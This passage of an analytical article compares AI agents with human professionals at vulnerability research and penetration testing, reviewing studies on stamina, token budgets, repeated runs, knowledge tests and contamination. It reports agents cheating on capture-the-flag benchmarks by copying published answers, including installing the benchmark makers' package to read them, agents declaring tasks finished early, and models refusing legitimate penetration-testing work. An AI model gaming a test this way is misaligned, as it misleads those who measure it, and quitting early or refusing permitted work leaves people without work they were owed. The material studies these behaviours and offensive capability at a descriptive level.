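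A tired programmer might also forget a temporary change, but would probably recognise it on seeing it again. The agent doesn't recognise the edit once the summaries have dropped it. Carlini's remedy is his second round of checks, in which another copy of the model tests the report on a clean installation. That copy rejects the report because it has none of the first copy's history.

That remedy works for a false report, but it can't help when a summary leaves out a justified suspicion. The agent then never returns to that part of the code and never reports the flaw, so the checking copy has nothing to examine. Carlini gave no figure for how often either kind of loss occurs.

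### Agents that stop early

Agents can also stop working. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025), a Stanford-led study, had ten professionals and several agents test the same university network of about 8,000 machines. The professionals, whom the researchers asked to work for at least ten hours, kept submitting vulnerabilities throughout. Most of the agents declared themselves finished early. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, did so in under 20 minutes, and CyAgent, a research scaffold, did so in just under two hours.

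These agents still had machines left to examine. They mostly submitted flaws of the kind a vulnerability scanner reports, and according to Lin and colleagues, they lost track of the overall task and then did only surface-level work. Two other agents never started because their models refused the job. Models sometimes refuse work that resembles a crime, and the software then goes unexamined, as it does when people turn down dull work.

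Ptacek's condition, that somebody tells the agent to keep searching, matters. The strongest evidence in the agents' favour comes from the same study. The researchers built their own scaffold, ARTEMIS, and ran it for 16 hours, but counted only the first ten to make the comparison with people fair. ARTEMIS divides the work into sessions. At the end of each one, it summarises its progress, clears the context and resumes where it left off, using a task list and notes. A separate component checks whether each finding is relevant and reproducible.

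One version of ARTEMIS used GPT-5, as did Codex and one of the CyAgent runs. The same model worked for less than 20 minutes in one scaffold, less than two hours in another and 16 hours in a third. Early stopping evidently depended on the scaffold as well as the model, so better engineering could overcome it. These models date from 2025, and their successors can sustain much longer tasks, so the 20-minute figure is a poor guide to what an agent would do in late 2026.

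An agent that is active for sixteen hours may not work equally well throughout. ARTEMIS usually left longer gaps between submissions than people did, which the researchers take as a sign of impressive performance over long periods, but it could also be a sign of slow progress. Dividing work into sessions relies on summarising and clearing the context, which is how Carlini's agent lost track of its own edit. A written task list preserves only what the agent puts on it, so the agent still has to recognise what belongs there.

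ARTEMIS also had trouble staying with a target. On one group of machines, 80% of the professionals found a flaw that let them take control. ARTEMIS reported some minor configuration mistakes in the same product and moved on. It failed partly because it couldn't easily operate the graphical interface. Lin and colleagues also blame its habit of submitting a finding immediately instead of investigating further, as the best professionals would.

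But people also fail to follow up on leads. One of the strongest professionals noted a vulnerable server that others later reported, but never went back to it. When ARTEMIS found something promising, it immediately assigned another agent to investigate in the background, so it was less likely to leave a lead unexamined while the main search continued elsewhere.

### Does every case get the same scrutiny?

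Cognitive stamina, as Ciocarlie and colleagues use the term, requires consistency as well as the ability to keep going. One way to test consistency is to give an agent the same case several times.

In a small test of this kind, the researchers in the Stanford-led study took four vulnerabilities that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed, and had ARTEMIS look for each one again with five different levels of help. It had one attempt of up to two hours at each level. ARTEMIS found all four at least once, so it had the necessary skill but had failed to apply it during the main test.

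More detailed hints did not always produce better results. One website saved text typed by one user and later ran it as code in another user's browser. ARTEMIS found this flaw with the most detailed hints, missed it with medium hints and found it with weaker ones. Better hints should not make a search worse, so chance probably decided at least one of these attempts. One run at each hint level is not enough to measure how much chance affects the results.

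Lin and colleagues also ran GPT-5 on a standard set of capture-the-flag puzzles. It solved 48.6% of them in the ARTEMIS scaffold and 45.9% in the CyAgent scaffold, and they attributed the gap to random variation between runs. They didn't publish repeated runs of the same scaffold, which would have measured that variation.

Carlini said on Security Cryptography Whatever that a model does roughly the same thing each time he runs it on a project, so he starts each run from a different file. Runs can follow the same general path, and so neglect the same parts of the program, but still differ in what they find, because chance decides whether the model recognises a flaw on that path.

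This kind of consistency isn't always useful. In an earlier project, Carlini's team gave the model test programs written for fuzzers. Some of these programs had bugs of their own, and the model kept reporting those instead of flaws in the software under test. A person might have lost interest in such useless answers after the second or third time.

In practice, not every file gets a careful reading. Before searching, Carlini has a model grade the files by how likely they are to contain something interesting, and he discards those with low grades. This is a sensible way to save money, and experts choose files in much the same way. But a flaw in a file that the model wrongly grades low will get no scrutiny, however tireless the later search is.

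A narrower version of the claim holds. If an agent starts afresh on every file, its chance of noticing a given flaw does not depend on how many files other runs have already covered. The result for any one file may still depend on luck. Human reviewers' performance varies too, but their attention may also fade as they review more files.

Starting an agent fresh on each file can make some flaws harder to find, because they become visible only when a reader combines facts from distant parts of a program. Fregnan and colleagues cite an experiment in which reviewers with greater working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind during a task, were better at finding such bugs. An agent that starts fresh has to rebuild its understanding of the wider program each time. If it instead works through the files in one long run, it may lose details as its context grows and is repeatedly summarized.

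## How much does working without rest add?

When an agent starts afresh on each attempt at a task, its thousandth attempt has the same chance of success, *p*, as its first. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all *n* fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 5%, that chance is 40% with 10 attempts and 92% with 50.

That calculation works for a single task but not for an average across tasks. A model could average a 5% success rate per attempt on 100 hypothetical tasks in several ways. If every task has a 5% chance per attempt, 50 attempts at each will solve about 92 of them. If the model always solves five tasks and never solves the other 95, 50 attempts will solve the same five as one attempt. If it has an even chance on ten tasks and no chance on the other 90, 50 attempts will almost certainly solve all ten. The average therefore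 can't show whether repeated attempts are worth paying for.

The correct method is to apply the formula to each task separately and then average the results, as in *More Bang for the Buck* (2026). Bay and Yearick prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) that this gives a lower figure than putting the average into the formula, unless all the tasks are equally hard. The difference can be large. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues studied repeated attempts on 128 mathematics problems. The chance of failing any one problem shrank exponentially, as the formula predicts, but the average failure rate fell far more slowly because a few problems had a tiny chance of success on each attempt. In one simple model of this effect, halving the share of unsolved problems takes four times as many attempts, and halving it again takes sixteen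 times the original number.

Attempts by one model also tend to resemble each other. Bay and Yearick examined five sessions in which a small Llama model made 256 attempts at each of 500 mathematics problems. A problem's success rate hardly changed between sessions, so the attempts behaved almost like independent draws, but the 256 attempts at a typical problem produced only about thirteen different answers. At least one attempt was right on 88% of the problems, but the most common answer was right on only 45%. Extra attempts therefore help far more when a checker can pick out the right answer.

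Repeated security runs overlap too. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) used a small model, gpt-5-mini, to judge 8,115 candidate flaws in Pillow, an image library. Two runs shared 79% of their findings. One run covered 72 to 78% of what each of three stronger models reported, and ten runs together covered 97 to 99%. If the small model had a 78% chance of reporting each finding in every run, ten runs would have missed almost none, so a few findings must have been much harder for it. The ten runs cost about $1,600. They stopped before the stage that tests findings by running the code, so any mistakes the models share would count as agreement.

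Runs of OpenAI's Codex security scaffold on the same library overlapped much less, so the variety depends partly on how the scaffold divides up the work. Variety can be useful. In *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026), researchers ran penetration-testing agents three times on each target. With one scaffold, the three runs together found considerably more real vulnerabilities than a single run, even though no run could see the results of earlier ones. False positives also accumulated, and the researchers warn that they may make repetition impractical in some set-ups.

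### What larger budgets have bought

In a longer run, unlike a repeated one, the agent can build on what it has already learned. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, and the testing company Irregular reported that a larger token budget had rarely changed results until late 2025, because most models soon got stuck. Newer models kept improving as the budget grew. Each doubling raised their success rate by about the same number of percentage points, so going from 25 to 50 million tokens helped about as much as going from one to two million. Models solved around 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Runs with the larger budget cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

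In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), AISI reported using up to 100 million tokens on a cyber range and expected further gains beyond that, especially for recent models. A fuller analysis from the institute, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), gives a more mixed picture. All ten models it examined on capture-the-flag puzzles were still improving at 50 million tokens, but on the range only three of five were still improving at 100 million. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had stalled at a low level, and the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, had levelled off near the top, with little left to gain.

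A curve counted as "still improving" if the last doubling of the budget added about 0.3 of a percentage point, which is a low bar. The models also learned after each submission whether they had solved the task, and someone looking for unknown flaws doesn't always get that feedback.

With larger token budgets, models can also finish longer tasks. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the research firm Lyptus found that GPT-5.3 Codex's 50% time horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the budget grew from two to ten million tokens. Part of a gain like this can come from the second try, rather than the extra tokens, if testers rerun only the tasks that the model failed.

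*More compute, more capability* (AISI, July 2026) estimates that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the leading models' horizon, at an 80% success rate, from about 2 hours to 14. The longest task in AISI's suite was 12 hours in May, so 14 hours is probably longer than any task in the test. In both estimates the horizon grew more slowly than the budget. Codex's horizon became 3.4 times as long with five times the tokens, and the leading models' horizon became seven times as long with twenty times the tokens.

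The newest curves come from a task much closer to real vulnerability research. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had seven models look for bugs in twelve components at the core of Windows, without the source code or any hint of where to look. The scaffold kept each model working until it had written three million tokens per component, so none could stop early, but their results still differed enormously.

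| Model | Distinct bugs found | Found in the last million tokens per component | Model cost per bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 116 | 43 | $37 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56 | 14 | $175 |
| Grok 4.7 | 25 | 1 | $165 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19 | 2 | $11 |
| Kimi K3 | 15 | 8 | $165 |
| GLM 5.3 | 13 | 5 | $386 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4 | 0 | $23 |

Grok submitted twelve reports in the last stretch, but only one described a new and valid bug. GPT-6 Sol found 51 bugs in its first million tokens per component, 22 in its second and 43 in its third, so it showed no sign of running out of bugs to find. Luck may explain some of these results, because each model had only one run per component. Also, 99 of Sol's 116 bugs were in three components that read disk images.

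Models that read more code did not find more bugs. Across the 84 runs, the number of functions a model examined had almost no correlation with the number of bugs it found (functions are the small units that make up a program). GLM looked at 113 of the 154 functions in which at least one model found a bug, but reported bugs in only 13 of them. Opus looked at 90 and reported bugs in 52. The logs are incomplete for twelve runs, but the pattern counts against the argument from scarce attention, because the weaker models looked in the right places and still failed to recognise or demonstrate the bugs there.

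An agent can also work for a long time without finishing what it starts. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (2026) analysed 300 runs in which a small model, Qwen3.8-Flash, looked for flaws in open-source software. On average, the model formed 32 hypotheses per run, started checking 24 and abandoned 63% of those checks, so it finished about nine. Checking took 74% of its time. A bigger token budget would help such an agent only if it used the extra tokens to finish the checks it had started.

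### The price of a success

Irregular measures value for money by the *cost per success*, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If every run costs the same, this is the cost of a run divided by *p*, its chance of success. At $10 a run, finding a flaw costs $200 on average if each run has a 5% chance of finding it, and $10,000 if the chance is 0.1%.

The token budget for each run also affects how many tokens a success takes. With a very small budget, hardly any run succeeds, so the number of tokens used per success is high. That number falls as the budget grows, then rises again once most of the extra tokens go to runs in which the model has already made a fatal mistake or met a problem it cannot solve. AISI and Irregular both saw this pattern on their harder tasks.

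Choosing a cheaper model can save far more than adjusting the budget. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) gives the price of a 100-million-token run as roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which anyone can download. On tasks that both models always solved, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus cost $12.50. On a cyber range, however, V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not a leading model for security work. About 70 V4-Pro runs cost as much as one Opus run, but the extra runs don't help if they all stall at the same step.

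Running the model may also cost less than checking its reports. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) covers a campaign of 1,000 runs with Claude Mythos Preview that cost under $20,000. If the campaign produced between 24 and 48 findings, the average cost per finding was under $833 at the low count and under $417 at the high count. The same paper estimates checking costs for Anthropic's earlier work on Firefox, where Mozilla received about five reports for every vulnerability it accepted. At half an hour to two hours of expert time per report, checking would add between $255 and $2,545 per accepted vulnerability. The range is wide because the paper had to assume the hours and wages, but even the low end is comparable to plausible model costs.

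### Tasks that suit large-scale search

Heelan forecasts that tokens will soon limit attackers more than staff numbers do, but this depends on the task. The agent needs a place to work, suitable tools, and a fast, accurate way to check solutions. It must be able to search for solutions and check them without human help.

Writing exploits meets these conditions, and Heelan tested it in January 2026. He had agents write exploits for a flaw in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript, with various defences switched on. Ten runs per agent, each with a limit of 30 million tokens, were enough for all but the hardest scenario. GPT-5.2 solved that one in just over three hours with 50 million tokens. The successful run cost about $50, but Heelan had four agents working in parallel, so he puts the true cost nearer $150. As the scenarios got harder, using more tokens kept producing solutions, and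 he ran out of budget before this stopped working. He cautions that the JavaScript programs inside Chrome and Firefox are at least ten times as complex as QuickJS.

An agent can also write exploits offline, where it has room to fail, but Heelan warns that an intrusion into a live network leaves no such room. He says tasks such as getting in, keeping access and taking data out require an agent to do some of its searching where defenders can see it.

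Working without rest helps less when each attempt risks detection. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of success and a 20% chance of detection, and detection ends the operation. The chance of ever succeeding is then at most 5 ÷ (5 + 20), or 20%, however many attempts the agent makes. With no risk of detection, 50 attempts would give a 92% chance of success. Better or stealthier attempts can raise the 20% limit. An attacker who doesn't care which organisation to rob can also start again elsewhere after being detected, so persistence still has some value in crimes of opportunity.

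The cyber ranges in AISI's tests had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so a wrong move usually wasted only tokens. The gains from large token budgets in those tests may be smaller on a network that somebody is watching.

### Software that nobody had time to read

In *Offense at Scale*, Irregular argues that most defences have relied on "attacker scarcity", the assumption that sophisticated attacks take rare expertise and a lot of time, so attackers can go after only a limited number of targets. In other words, defenders have relied on the shortage of attention that Ptacek describes.

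Cheap repeated runs weaken that protection most for neglected software, where the easy flaws remain. Each run is more likely to succeed there than on a browser (*p* is higher), so each success costs less, and a cheap model may be good enough.

In an experiment described by PentesterLab (2026), a security training company, Eddie Zhang tried several tools on an unpublished flaw in phpIPAM, a web program for tracking network addresses. An autonomous agent missed it after almost 12 hours and 60 million tokens, and leading models found it only sometimes. A model on Zhang's own hardware found it every time, using a simple scaffold that went through the code file by file. That took 120 million tokens, but if you already own the machine, the main cost is electricity. The same scaffold later found a previously unknown flaw in another program within eight hours.

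Finding the phpIPAM flaw depended on how many of the files a model opened, whereas reading more functions hardly mattered in the Windows tests. This is probably because the phpIPAM flaw was easier to recognise. Almost every model spotted it once it reached the right file, but models often missed the Windows bugs even when they had the right function in front of them. One flaw in one program is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that stamina helps most where flaws are easy to recognise.

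PentesterLab also reports a test on zlib, a compression library that many people have reviewed. OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber rated another reading of the code as unlikely to be productive and worked on building a fuzzing setup instead. For a company with hundreds of small programs that nobody has reviewed, it could be worth paying for a model to read every file after each significant change, though attackers can use models the same way.

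### Stamina, many copies and money

People who credit a model's results to its tirelessness often treat three advantages as one. A single run can go on for a long time, many copies can run at once, and tokens can cost much less than an expert's time. None of the studies above varied these separately, so deciding how much each contributed takes some judgement.

A worker who never stopped would do 4.2 times as much as an equally fast and skilled person who worked 40 of the week's 168 hours. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports a claim by the security company Palo Alto Networks that leading models did the equivalent of a full year's penetration testing in under three weeks, which is more than 17 times as fast. Even if the human testers kept ordinary office hours, at least another factor of four must have come from faster work or from many copies working at once. The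 claim is also about effort, and a year's effort does not necessarily produce a year's worth of useful findings.

One long run is hardest to replace with many short ones when each step depends on the ones before it. AISI estimates that its range The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours. No model it tested completed the range with a budget below 30 million tokens, so thirty separate runs of one million tokens each would all have failed. McFadyen and colleagues found that dividing a fixed budget among parallel attempts helped most on stand-alone questions and least on tasks such as software engineering, where the agent works in an environment that keeps its earlier changes. They left security tasks out of that comparison, but a long attack also builds on its earlier steps.

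Running many copies of a model helps more when the work splits into independent parts, such as reading 1,000 files or starting 1,000 searches from different places. The copies save calendar time but don't reduce the total work, so 1,000 runs cost the same in one night as over three years. Human teams can divide work the same way, but training another expert takes years, while starting another copy takes moments.

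Money limits how long a model can work and how many copies can run, because every extra hour and every extra copy uses tokens. The budget curves therefore measure the effect of spending as much as the effect of stamina. For neglected software, low cost probably accounts for most of the gain, since people could always read a small web program from beginning to end.

Token use explains much less of the results on the Windows components. Every model had the same token budget and used all of it, yet the best found 29 times as many bugs as the worst. DeepSeek was the cheapest at $11 per bug, but it found only two more bugs in its last million tokens per component.

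## How far does broad knowledge go?

An attack that crosses several fields of security usually takes a team. Ciocarlie and colleagues write that successful attacks are often the joint work of specialists, who combine their contributions into increasingly complex chains. A single language model can connect facts that would otherwise be spread across several people.

The number of possible connections between fields grows faster than the number of fields. Six fields, for instance, form 15 pairs. An expert in two of them can connect only one pair without help. Three such experts with no field in common cover all six, but they can connect the other 12 pairs only by talking to each other. A model with knowledge of all six could connect any of the 15 pairs on its own, though it may not.

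### Flaws where components meet

Some flaws come from a combination of parts rather than from any one part. In *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, Ptacek describes one that programmers fixed more than ten years ago. Ruby on Rails, a popular toolkit for building websites, accepted data from visitors in a format called YAML. The code that read this format could create any kind of object inside the program, and some objects ran code as the program set them up. Together, these three facts let a stranger run commands on the website's server. They had all been true for a long time before anyone combined them, and the discovery caused weeks of disruption for everyone who used Rails.

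Ptacek argues that a model trained on the world's open-source web code already contains all three facts. A user wouldn't need to mention Rails or YAML and could just ask whether an anonymous visitor could take control of the site. This is plausible, but the Rails case can't test it, because the attack has been public for so long that a current model may simply remember it.

The case is also weaker evidence for the value of broad knowledge than it seems, because all three facts concern web frameworks. One specialist could have known them all, yet specialists still took years to put them together. Knowing several fields should matter more when, for example, an attack starts in a browser and then has to get past the operating system's defences.

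### Recalling, recognising and acting

Recalling a fact, recognising where it applies and acting on it are different abilities. Someone can define a bug class in an exam but miss an example of it in code, or spot the example but fail to write a working exploit. The argument that broad knowledge makes language models superhuman at security work depends on all three abilities.

Recall is the easiest part of broad knowledge to test. *CyberCertBench* (Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer, 2026) tested models on questions from professional certification exams, which typically have a pass mark of about 80%. The best models passed Cisco's exams on general networking and security. But the best score on questions about configuring one vendor's products was 62.4%, and only Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed on a formal standard for the security of industrial equipment. The newer Claude 4.5 Sonnet did worse on that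 standard. Keppler and colleagues point out that such specialised material is scarcer in training data than general computing knowledge.

Models also have gaps in ordinary subjects. *The Digital Cybersecurity Expert* (2025) divided the field into 345 points of knowledge and found models at or near expert level on 276 of them. The other 69 included basic network protocols as well as rarer topics, though the models still answered 80 to 90% of questions correctly on 40 of the 69.

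Ji, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared recall with recognition in *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges*. They extracted 1,996 pieces of technical knowledge from published solutions to contest puzzles, turned each into a multiple-choice question, and then asked the same question without the options. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered 88% correctly with the options and 51% without them. Picking a suitable technique from a list is easier than thinking of one. Lucky guesses explain little of the difference, because with four options per question, a model that guessed whenever it didn't know would need to know about 84% of the answers to score 88%.

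Five undergraduate contest players also did better with answer options, scoring 63% with them and 33% without on samples of the same questions. They scored lower than GPT-4o on both versions, and their score fell by a slightly larger proportion when the options were removed. The sample is small and the students aren't professionals, but the results suggest that people, like models, find it easier to recognize answers than to recall them.

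Models had even more trouble applying their knowledge. In the earlier studies that Ji and colleagues reviewed, models solved at most 30% of even the simpler puzzles. They often identified the right technique but failed because they lacked a program they needed or couldn't debug their own scripts.

By late 2025, knowledge tests had stopped separating strong models from weak ones. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches et al., 2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 87% on a large knowledge test, while Qwen3-32B, a small model that anyone can download, scored 88%. But on Cybench, a standard set of capture-the-flag puzzles, GPT-5 solved 28% and Qwen solved 10%. The researchers work for a company whose own models were tested, but that doesn't affect the comparison between GPT-5 and Qwen.

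Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares four downloadable models on a knowledge test and two practical tests. In the first practical test, the models attacked ten practice machines. The testers told each model what kinds of flaw were present and what steps to take, and if it failed a step, they gave it the answer so it could try the next. In the second, the models worked on 40 Cybench puzzles without such help and had ten attempts at each.

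| Model | Knowledge questions answered correctly | Steps completed on practice machines, with help | Puzzles solved without help, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.5% | 54.2% | 7 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 69.0% | 53.7% | 10 |
| Code World Model | 63.6% | 41.0% | 10 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.4% | 41.9% | 11 |

None of the four models fully took over a practice machine. With help, the two that knew most completed more of the steps than the other two. Without help, the one that knew most solved the fewest puzzles. This would make sense if knowledge is useful mainly once somebody has said where it applies. But with only four models and a difference of four puzzles, the reversal could be due to chance.

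Even without hints, the solver of a typical capture-the-flag puzzle knows which machine to attack and that it has a vulnerability, according to *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026). Someone reviewing real code doesn't know whether there is anything to find.

The strongest models of 2026 are much better at acting on what they know. In *ExploitGym*, which tests whether models can turn known vulnerabilities into exploits, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 and GPT-5.5 on 120. Anthropic reports that when it released Mythos Preview, no public exploit test was hard enough to measure the model's ability. The low practical scores above therefore describe older or weaker models, but they still show that a good exam result is poor evidence of practical skill.

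### Answers in the training data

A model can also do well on a test because its training data contained the answers, a problem researchers call contamination. Capture-the-flag puzzles are especially prone to it because contestants publish detailed solutions after each event. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) warns that people easily mistake memorised solutions for reasoning. Existing detection methods use statistics for a whole test, so they can't show whether any particular success came from reasoning or memory.

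*CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) estimated the effect of contamination by testing three models on old puzzles and on puzzles from five contests still under way, for which nobody had published solutions. The models solved 14.4% of the old puzzles and 6.3% of the new ones. Contamination may not explain the whole difference, because the new puzzles may have been harder.

In a second test, Lee and colleagues told two of the models not to use any prior knowledge of the old puzzles. Their successes fell from 49 out of 360 to 35. This isn't conclusive either, because the instruction also restricted the models to their own reasoning, which may have discouraged them from using legitimate general knowledge. Memory probably inflated the scores on the old puzzles, but neither test shows by how much.

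Lee and colleagues distinguish contamination from cheating, in which an agent looks up a solution during the test. When they gave an agent web search, its success rate on the old puzzles rose from 12.6% to 24.1%. They found 71 attempts at cheating in its logs, and in 63 of these the agent copied the answer outright. On one puzzle, it installed a software package published by the benchmark's makers and read the answer from it.

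Tests of defensive work have the same weakness. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) asked models about a public exercise in investigating an attack, but gave them no tools for examining the evidence. Some models still produced a substantial share of the answers.

One remedy is to test models on flaws that nobody has found yet. Carlini and colleagues tested Mythos Preview this way because a model that reproduces a known vulnerability may only be remembering it, while a zero-day cannot have been in the training data. Eddie Zhang's phpIPAM test, described earlier, had the same advantage. According to PentesterLab, the models had no advisory, public fix or write-up to repeat, so those that identified the flaw must have recognised it from general knowledge of similar mistakes. This is how broad knowledge is supposed to help.

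### Giving the agent hints

The hint trials in the Stanford-led study offer some evidence about how well a model can recognize flaws on a real network. Lin and colleagues gave ARTEMIS five levels of help, from detailed hints to just the machine to examine, and it eventually found all four flaws it had missed.

ARTEMIS found the flaw it was looking for in 7 of 12 attempts with the three most helpful levels of hint, and in 1 of 8 with the two least helpful. (The paper's table and text differ on which hints worked for one flaw, but the pattern is the same either way.) Lin and colleagues conclude that the agent's main weakness was identifying patterns of vulnerability, not technical execution, meaning that it often failed to recognise where its knowledge applied.

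This reading is reasonable, though a hint does more than aid recognition. ARTEMIS had to divide its time among about 8,000 machines in the main test, but in these trials it could spend up to two hours on one. When it failed with little help, it had often reported a minor flaw on the same machine, so it may have moved on before examining the relevant part. The explanation also fits one of the four flaws poorly, since ARTEMIS missed it partly because it had trouble using a graphical interface, which is a problem of execution.

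### Lending expertise to a novice

A model can also supply the hints while a person follows them. *I’ve never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) describes how a reporter with no coding experience at CyberScoop, a security news site, used two free models to find, test and report a vulnerability in six hours. The flaw was in an add-on that more than 40,000 sites used with WordPress, a program for running websites. An outside organisation confirmed it 24 hours later.

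Otto used the models to choose the target as well as to examine it. Google's Gemini suggested WordPress add-ons, particularly those that manage files. Otto wanted software that was popular and competently written, but complex enough to hide a mistake. On the model's instructions, Otto searched the code for a certain label without knowing what it meant, treating unfamiliar terms "like directions on a map".

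The flaw is a well-documented type of bug, in which an attacker tricks a logged-in administrator's browser into making changes the administrator didn't intend. An experienced WordPress researcher could have found it. The case therefore shows that a model helped somebody without security expertise do what an expert could do, but it doesn't show whether models surpass the best people. It is also a single success, and a reporter who had found nothing in six hours might not have published a story.

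Carlini and colleagues report that engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to look for serious vulnerabilities overnight and had a complete, working exploit by morning. Carlini and colleagues don't say how many such requests failed. But if novices can get results like this even occasionally, many more people can now do work that used to require a specialist, whether or not the best specialists are still better at it.

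### Techniques that nobody wrote down

The researcher Ptacek rates most highly objects that much technique was never written down. This researcher accepts that agents will produce working zero-days in practically everything, but doubts whether they can work out undocumented techniques for themselves. Experts may leave a technique undocumented because it is worth more as a secret, or because they picked it up through practice and never needed to explain it.

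Ptacek replies that "most exploit development isn't new science". Ptacek says deep insight sometimes matters, but so do determination, luck, basic programming and debugging skill, familiarity with the literature, and "who your friends are". Models look strong on several of these. But Ptacek concedes part of the objection by including the last one. Some of what experts know passes privately between people, and a model trained on public text has no access to those conversations.

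Both researchers could be right, since Ptacek is talking about the bulk of valuable findings and the other about the most sophisticated ones. If so, models could outperform the typical professional while the best individuals stayed ahead on methods only they knew.

Some evidence suggests that models depend on published technique. *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal*, an April 2026 essay, attributes agents' recent jump in exploitation skill to what they learned from contest solutions, research papers and conference talks. Meta tested its four models on twelve private exploitation tasks, and each solved only one or two. One of the main reasons they failed was that they couldn't develop techniques beyond widely documented ones. But these models were far weaker at security work than the leaders of 2026, so their limits are a poor guide to what the leaders can do.

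Heelan's experiments with stronger models are more informative. His agents' exploits for QuickJS got around its defences through known gaps, which Heelan says human exploit developers typically use too, and didn't break any of the defences in a new, general way. In the hardest scenario, though, GPT-5.2 took an approach that was new to him and that he couldn't find described online. He wouldn't be surprised if contest players and professionals already knew it and had never written it down.

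If he is right, the model worked out for itself the kind of technique that, according to the objection, it may lack. It did so because it could experiment until something worked. This is only one example, and a web search can't rule out similar material in the training data, but the case is evidence against assuming that models can never work out undocumented techniques.

A later discovery supports Ptacek's point about boring findings. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Is Breaking the Entire Structure of Software That Powers the World* that the security firm Calif used an OpenAI model to find a critical flaw in Java, a programming language that about 90% of Fortune 500 companies use. The flaw was in a component that turns encoded text back into ordinary data, which is about as dull as font code. A researcher took an hour to find it and two more to develop an exploit, and spent less than $200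 on tokens. However, the researcher was a professional, and exploiting a flaw in a dull component can still take considerable skill.

### What public text leaves out

Some knowledge is missing from training data because it concerns a single organisation. Its staff may know that one old server runs the payroll, or that managers would rather tolerate a weakness than switch a machine off. Ciocarlie and colleagues note that installations differ in their software, circumstances and acceptable risk, so security settings written for one rarely suit another. They expect agents to observe how each system behaves and write settings to match, but they didn't test this.

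Training data also has a cutoff date, so it doesn't cover vulnerabilities disclosed later. Search tools largely solve this problem, because disclosures are public. Looking up the answer spoils a test, as it did for Lee and colleagues, but it is the right way for a defender to check whether a product has a known flaw. Giving models manuals could probably fix much of their weakness on vendors' products too, although Keppler and colleagues didn't try this.

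Search can distract an agent, however. When ARTEMIS had trouble with that graphical interface, it searched online for vulnerabilities in the same version of the product and overlooked the flaw that would have given it control. Public information about a product doesn't show how a particular copy is configured.

Supplying documents directly to models has had mixed results. Ji and colleagues built an agent that fetched relevant passages from a collection of technical knowledge, and it solved 73 of 100 puzzles, compared with 39 before. They had also given it better tools, so the documents may explain only part of the improvement. *When Skills Don't Help* (2026) gave agents written procedures for attacking systems and tested them on 15 challenges. The success rate rose by 8.9 percentage points, equivalent to four more successes in 45 runs, but the agents used about 60 times as many tokens. The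 gain wasn't statistically significant, though a test this small could easily miss a real benefit.

Giving a model general procedures may add little because it has already learned most of them from public text. Facts about one project are more likely to be new to it. PentesterLab describes Security Context, a tool that gathers a project's past vulnerabilities and fixes for an agent to use in a review. PentesterLab thinks this history may be more useful than another general checklist because bugs tend to cluster, but it gives no measurements. It also warns that querying such a service over the internet reveals which project the user is investigating.

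Access to internal documents helps only with what somebody has written down and kept up to date. An agent can sometimes work out an undocumented technique by experimenting, as GPT-5.2 did on QuickJS. But somebody has to tell it the organisation's priorities, because experimenting on a server won't reveal that the finance director needs it running on Friday.

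## How do models do against professionals on the same tasks?

The most direct way to compare models with professionals is to give both the same network, instructions and number of hours. Lin and colleagues did this in their 2025 study of a university's computer science networks. They paid ten professionals $2,000 each, and ran six existing agents and two versions of ARTEMIS on the same networks.

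All the entrants worked from the same kind of virtual machine, with an ordinary student's access rights. The university maintains its machines, scanning them every month for known flaws and setting deadlines for fixing them. The professionals were evidently competent, because each of the ten found at least one critical flaw that gave them control of a system or an administrator's powers. But they were recruited through word of mouth and calls in security communities, and they reported their own experience, so it is hard to say how they compare with the rest of the profession.

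### How ARTEMIS came second

Lin and colleagues scored each flaw by adding points for severity to points for technical difficulty. Severity earned 8 points for a critical flaw and 2 for a low-risk one. Difficulty covered both detecting and exploiting the flaw. An entrant who only confirmed that a flaw existed lost a few points instead of gaining any for exploitation. This formula favours difficult flaws, unlike ordinary penetration tests, which favour flaws that are easy to exploit.

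| Entrant | Rank | Reports | Valid | Severity points | Difficulty points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 1 | 13 | 100% | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, several models | 2 | 11 | 82% | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 |
| Second professional | 3 | 8 | 100% | 45 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
| Third professional | 4 | 13 | 100% | 64 | 21.8 | 85.8 |
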